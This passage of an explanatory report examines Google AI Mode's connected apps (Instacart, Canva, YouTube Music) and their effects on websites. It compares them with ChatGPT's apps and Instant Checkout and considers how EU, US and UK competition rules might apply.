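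Instacart seems unlikely to lose all its advertising revenue, because users still have to open Instacart to pay. PYMNTS's *Instacart’s Data Advantage Is Now a Personal Shopper* describes a system that recommends products based on what is already in the cart, such as vanilla extract when the cart contains flour and eggs. It could presumably do the same with a cart that AI Mode filled.

Instacart's third-quarter results show no damage so far. Advertising and other revenue per order rose 12% from a year earlier, by Rijo's calculation, in the quarter when AI Mode gained its Instacart connection. But if few people used the connection, its effect would be too small to show in a company-wide average. Analysts could not ask about it on the November earnings call, because Instacart cancelled the call after agreeing to sell itself to the delivery company DoorDash. *DoorDash to acquire Instacart in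 $17B deal as Q3 revenue climbs 34%* (Gritton, 2026) covers the agreement, which may not close before 2028.

The loss of direct contact with customers is harder to price. Instacart has built its own AI assistant, and Rogers said that orders placed through it are larger than the company's average of $115. This may be partly because people planning a big shop are more likely to try an assistant. Instacart would clearly prefer households to plan meals with its own assistant. If they use AI Mode instead, Google learns what the food is for, such as a dinner party, and Instacart may see only the shopping list.

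Instacart would still have this problem if it stayed out of AI Mode, because customers could plan their meals there and order from one of the four chains that joined in November. Those chains can use AI Mode to take orders without going through a marketplace that also sells their competitors' groceries. Instacart is partly protected because its software runs more than 380 grocery sites, and it can earn money from orders placed on those sites.

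Canva has less to lose from a drop in browsing because it relies on subscriptions more than advertising. A user who taps a design in AI Mode arrives in Canva's editor, where the company can offer paid features. They may skip the template gallery, but they have already shown that they want to make something. Canva gains most if many of these users are new to it.

The bigger danger for Canva is that users won't need it. Google's own models can generate images, so someone who wants a simple flyer might get one from Google instead of opening a design app. Canva will also have to compete with Adobe in AI Mode once Adobe joins.

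### Recipe, template and music sites

People have long used ordinary search to help plan a barbecue, make a flyer or put together a party playlist, which are Google's three launch examples. A search for barbecue ideas leads to food blogs and recipe sites, many of which earn money from ads on their pages. A search for flyer templates leads to design sites, and one for party songs leads to music magazines and playlists on streaming services.

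AI Mode can already answer such requests without the user visiting any of these sites, although it includes links. Connected apps also handle what the user does next. For example, some recipe sites have buttons for ordering the ingredients from Instacart, and AI Mode now lets users do this before they have opened a recipe.

Search Engine Land warns that the feature could affect how much "traffic, visibility and control" brands get after a search. Search Engine Journal says visibility could come to depend on being a connected app as well as on ranking. A template site could rank first for "vintage sale flyer" and still lose the user to Canva, because AI Mode can't send the site a task.

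Recipe sites are probably less exposed than template sites or magazines that publish song lists. A user with a full Instacart cart still needs to know how long to cook the ribs, so they may still want the recipe, though AI Mode could supply that too. A Canva template directly replaces one from another site. A YouTube Music playlist can also easily replace a magazine's list of summer songs, because it is ready to play.

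Websites can now apply to become connected apps, but this suits some better than others. A template site could use AI Mode to bring people to its editor, much as Canva does. A food blog that offered its recipes through an app would help users avoid the pages that carry its ads, so it would need another source of income, such as subscriptions or a commission on groceries.

The best-known measurement of how AI answers affect visits to websites predates connected apps by more than a year. The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025) followed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one.

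This doesn't prove that the summaries caused the whole difference. Google tends to show them for questions, which may need fewer clicks than other searches. The data also cover AI Overviews rather than AI Mode, which Google had not yet opened to all US adults, and they don't measure what happens when a user can send a task to Instacart.

Google rejected Pew's method and said its sample of searches was unrepresentative. In August 2025, Google's head of Search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks from Search to websites were "relatively stable" from year to year and that their average quality had improved, but she gave no underlying numbers.

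Pew's finding and Google's can both be true. If clicks fell from 15 to 12 per 100 searches while the number of searches grew by a quarter, total clicks would stay the same. A stable total could also hide a large shift from food blogs to other kinds of site. Google has since tried to make links more prominent. 9to5Google's *Google brings full AI Mode prompt box to Chrome address bar* mentions five updates meant to boost links in AI Mode and the Gemini app and to support the web.

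No published study appears to have measured the effect of connected apps alone. A useful study would compare similar requests from people with and without a linked app, and count how often each group then visited a recipe or template site.

### Apps and checkout in ChatGPT

Google was late to connected apps. OpenAI introduced its tools for building ChatGPT apps in October 2025, nine months before AI Mode had connected apps. Canva was among the first apps in ChatGPT, and Instacart followed that December. SiliconANGLE's *Google AI Mode gets more useful* describes the July launch as helping Google compete better with ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which both already worked with outside apps.

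OpenAI was also more ambitious about payment. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that it began with sellers on Etsy and that more than a million Shopify merchants would follow. OpenAI planned to take "a small fee" from each sale, according to Retail Insight Network. In December, OpenAI announced that Instacart was the first company to offer checkout inside its own ChatGPT app.

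Instant Checkout, OpenAI's buy button in ChatGPT, lasted about six months. Mishra (2026), in *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps*, reports that OpenAI moved away from it in March 2026 and began working with retailers on dedicated apps. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026), less than 1% of shoppers completed a purchase with the button, compared with an industry average of 3% to 4%. Few merchants had adopted it.

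The comparison may be a little unfair to ChatGPT, since someone asking a chatbot about sofas is often further from buying than someone on a furniture shop's website. But merchants had little reason to wait for the numbers to improve. Shopify moved payment back to its merchants' own stores. Walmart called the original experience "rudimentary" and planned to bring its own assistant, Sparky, into ChatGPT.

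In March, Instacart was the only company whose ChatGPT app supported direct checkout, according to Shopifreaks. Groceries may suit payment in a chat better than most products because people buy many of the same things every week and Instacart already has their address and card.

| | AI Mode | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| First outside apps | July 2026 | October 2025 |
| Paying for an Instacart order | In Instacart's app or on its website | Inside the chat, from December 2025 |
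| Paying other merchants | Depends on the merchant; Google also has its own purchase feature | In merchants' apps or on their websites, after the change of March 2026 |

So for most products, ChatGPT ended up working much as AI Mode's connected apps did at launch. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* points out that sending shoppers to a merchant's website makes ChatGPT a source of referrals, as search engines have always been. Google has much more experience with referrals.

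The hand-off may even suit Instacart better than payment inside a chat. The extra step will make some people give up before they finish, but those who continue see Instacart's own pages, where it can show recommendations and ads. The hand-off is better for Instacart if the extra advertising is worth more than the lost orders, and the company is well placed to compare the two.

App companies can work with both Google and OpenAI. Rogers named OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini as Instacart's partners, and PYMNTS's *Instacart Delivers Strong Q4 as AI Speeds Platform Expansion* adds Microsoft. If the same apps are available everywhere, an assistant gains little advantage from its list of apps. Google's strengths are AI Mode's billion monthly users and people's habit of starting with a search. Google still has to persuade those users to link an account, which ChatGPT's users have had longer to do.

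### YouTube Music and its missing rivals

YouTube Music was the only music service in Search in late October, and no rival appears to have joined it since. None of the apps that Google added in November or has promised to add next is a general music service.

This arrangement helps Google. A Spotify subscriber who asks AI Mode for a party playlist can save it only to YouTube Music, which they may not pay for. They could copy the songs into Spotify by hand, but some will find it easier to open YouTube Music. Even if AI Mode adds Spotify a few months later, these people may stay on YouTube Music because AI Mode defaults to the app they used last.

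Google can reply that the list is simply short. It launched with one app for each of three tasks, and YouTube Music was the easiest music service to include because Google owns it. Mistry and Araújo said from the start that more apps would follow. In August, Google also announced Pandora, a competitor to YouTube Music, for the Gemini app, and apps have usually come to Search after the Gemini app.

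According to 石井 (2026), in *AI モード/Gemini「コネクテッド アプリ プラットフォーム」開発者向けにリリース*, developers previously had to handle connections to AI Mode and the Gemini app separately. With the new developer platform, a music company can apply for both in one place, although Southern's October report describes a preview rather than open access.

For now, the more likely explanation for YouTube Music's lack of a rival is that the roster is still at an early stage. Four months is a short time, and most apps in the Gemini app hadn't reached Search either. But Google has added four competitors to Instacart and promised one to Canva, the two launch apps it doesn't own. The explanation will be less convincing if other categories keep filling up and music doesn't. Evidence that Google had refused a music service's application, or kept it waiting longer than comparable apps, would count strongly against Google. A rival's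 decision not to apply would count in Google's favor.

### What competition law covers

The most directly relevant rule is Article 6(5) of the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which bars Google from ranking its own services more favorably in Search than similar services from other companies. On July 23, 2026, a week after connected apps reached AI Mode, the European Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule. The fine was part of a combined €890 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*) that also covered restrictions on app developers in the Google Play store.

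The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) covers services including shopping comparison, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games, but not music. The finding doesn't cover AI Overviews either, according to Rijo's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026).

The Commission's reasoning could still extend to a music app. Rijo sets out its test in three parts:

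1. Google offers a service that is distinct from Search and appears in or beside the results.
2. Other companies offer similar services that Search also ranks.
3. Google treats its own service more favorably.

YouTube Music seems to meet the first part. The Commission treats a feature as distinct from Search if it lets people do something on the page other than search the internet, such as play a game. Saving a playlist to a music library looks similar. The second part is also fairly easy to meet, since Spotify's pages appear in ordinary Google results.

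The third part would be the hardest to settle. A regulator could argue that YouTube Music gets better treatment because AI Mode can send tasks to it but not to Spotify. Google could answer that a list of connected apps isn't a ranking, that users choose which apps to link, and that competitors can apply on the same terms. The last answer would be much stronger if Google had accepted a competitor.

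This case is hypothetical for now because Google has launched connected apps in Search only in the US. But the Commission's decision gives Google a reason to add a second music service before it brings the feature to Europe.

Google is also fighting two EU orders that are separate from the decision on how it ranks its own services. One requires it to help AI competitors access its services, and the other requires it to share search data. These orders matter more to OpenAI and rival search engines than to Spotify. Tuoi Tre News' *Google challenges EU orders to open up to AI, search-engine rivals* (2026) reports that Google challenged both in September, arguing that they would weaken privacy safeguards. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) also covers the search-data appeal.

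In the US, where people can use the feature, the main court order focuses on how Google distributes its products and shares search data, not on which music services it includes in AI Mode. In September 2025, after finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, Judge Amit Mehta barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. He also ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. These remedies could help a competing search engine or AI assistant reach users. Google appealed in January 2026.

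The UK's approach is closer to the EU's. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the regulator set rules for how Google behaves. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026, the regulator proposed requiring Google to rank results fairly, including in its AI features. If Google brought connected apps to the UK while that designation applied, the regulator could examine the choice of music services in AI Mode but not the same choice in the Gemini app.
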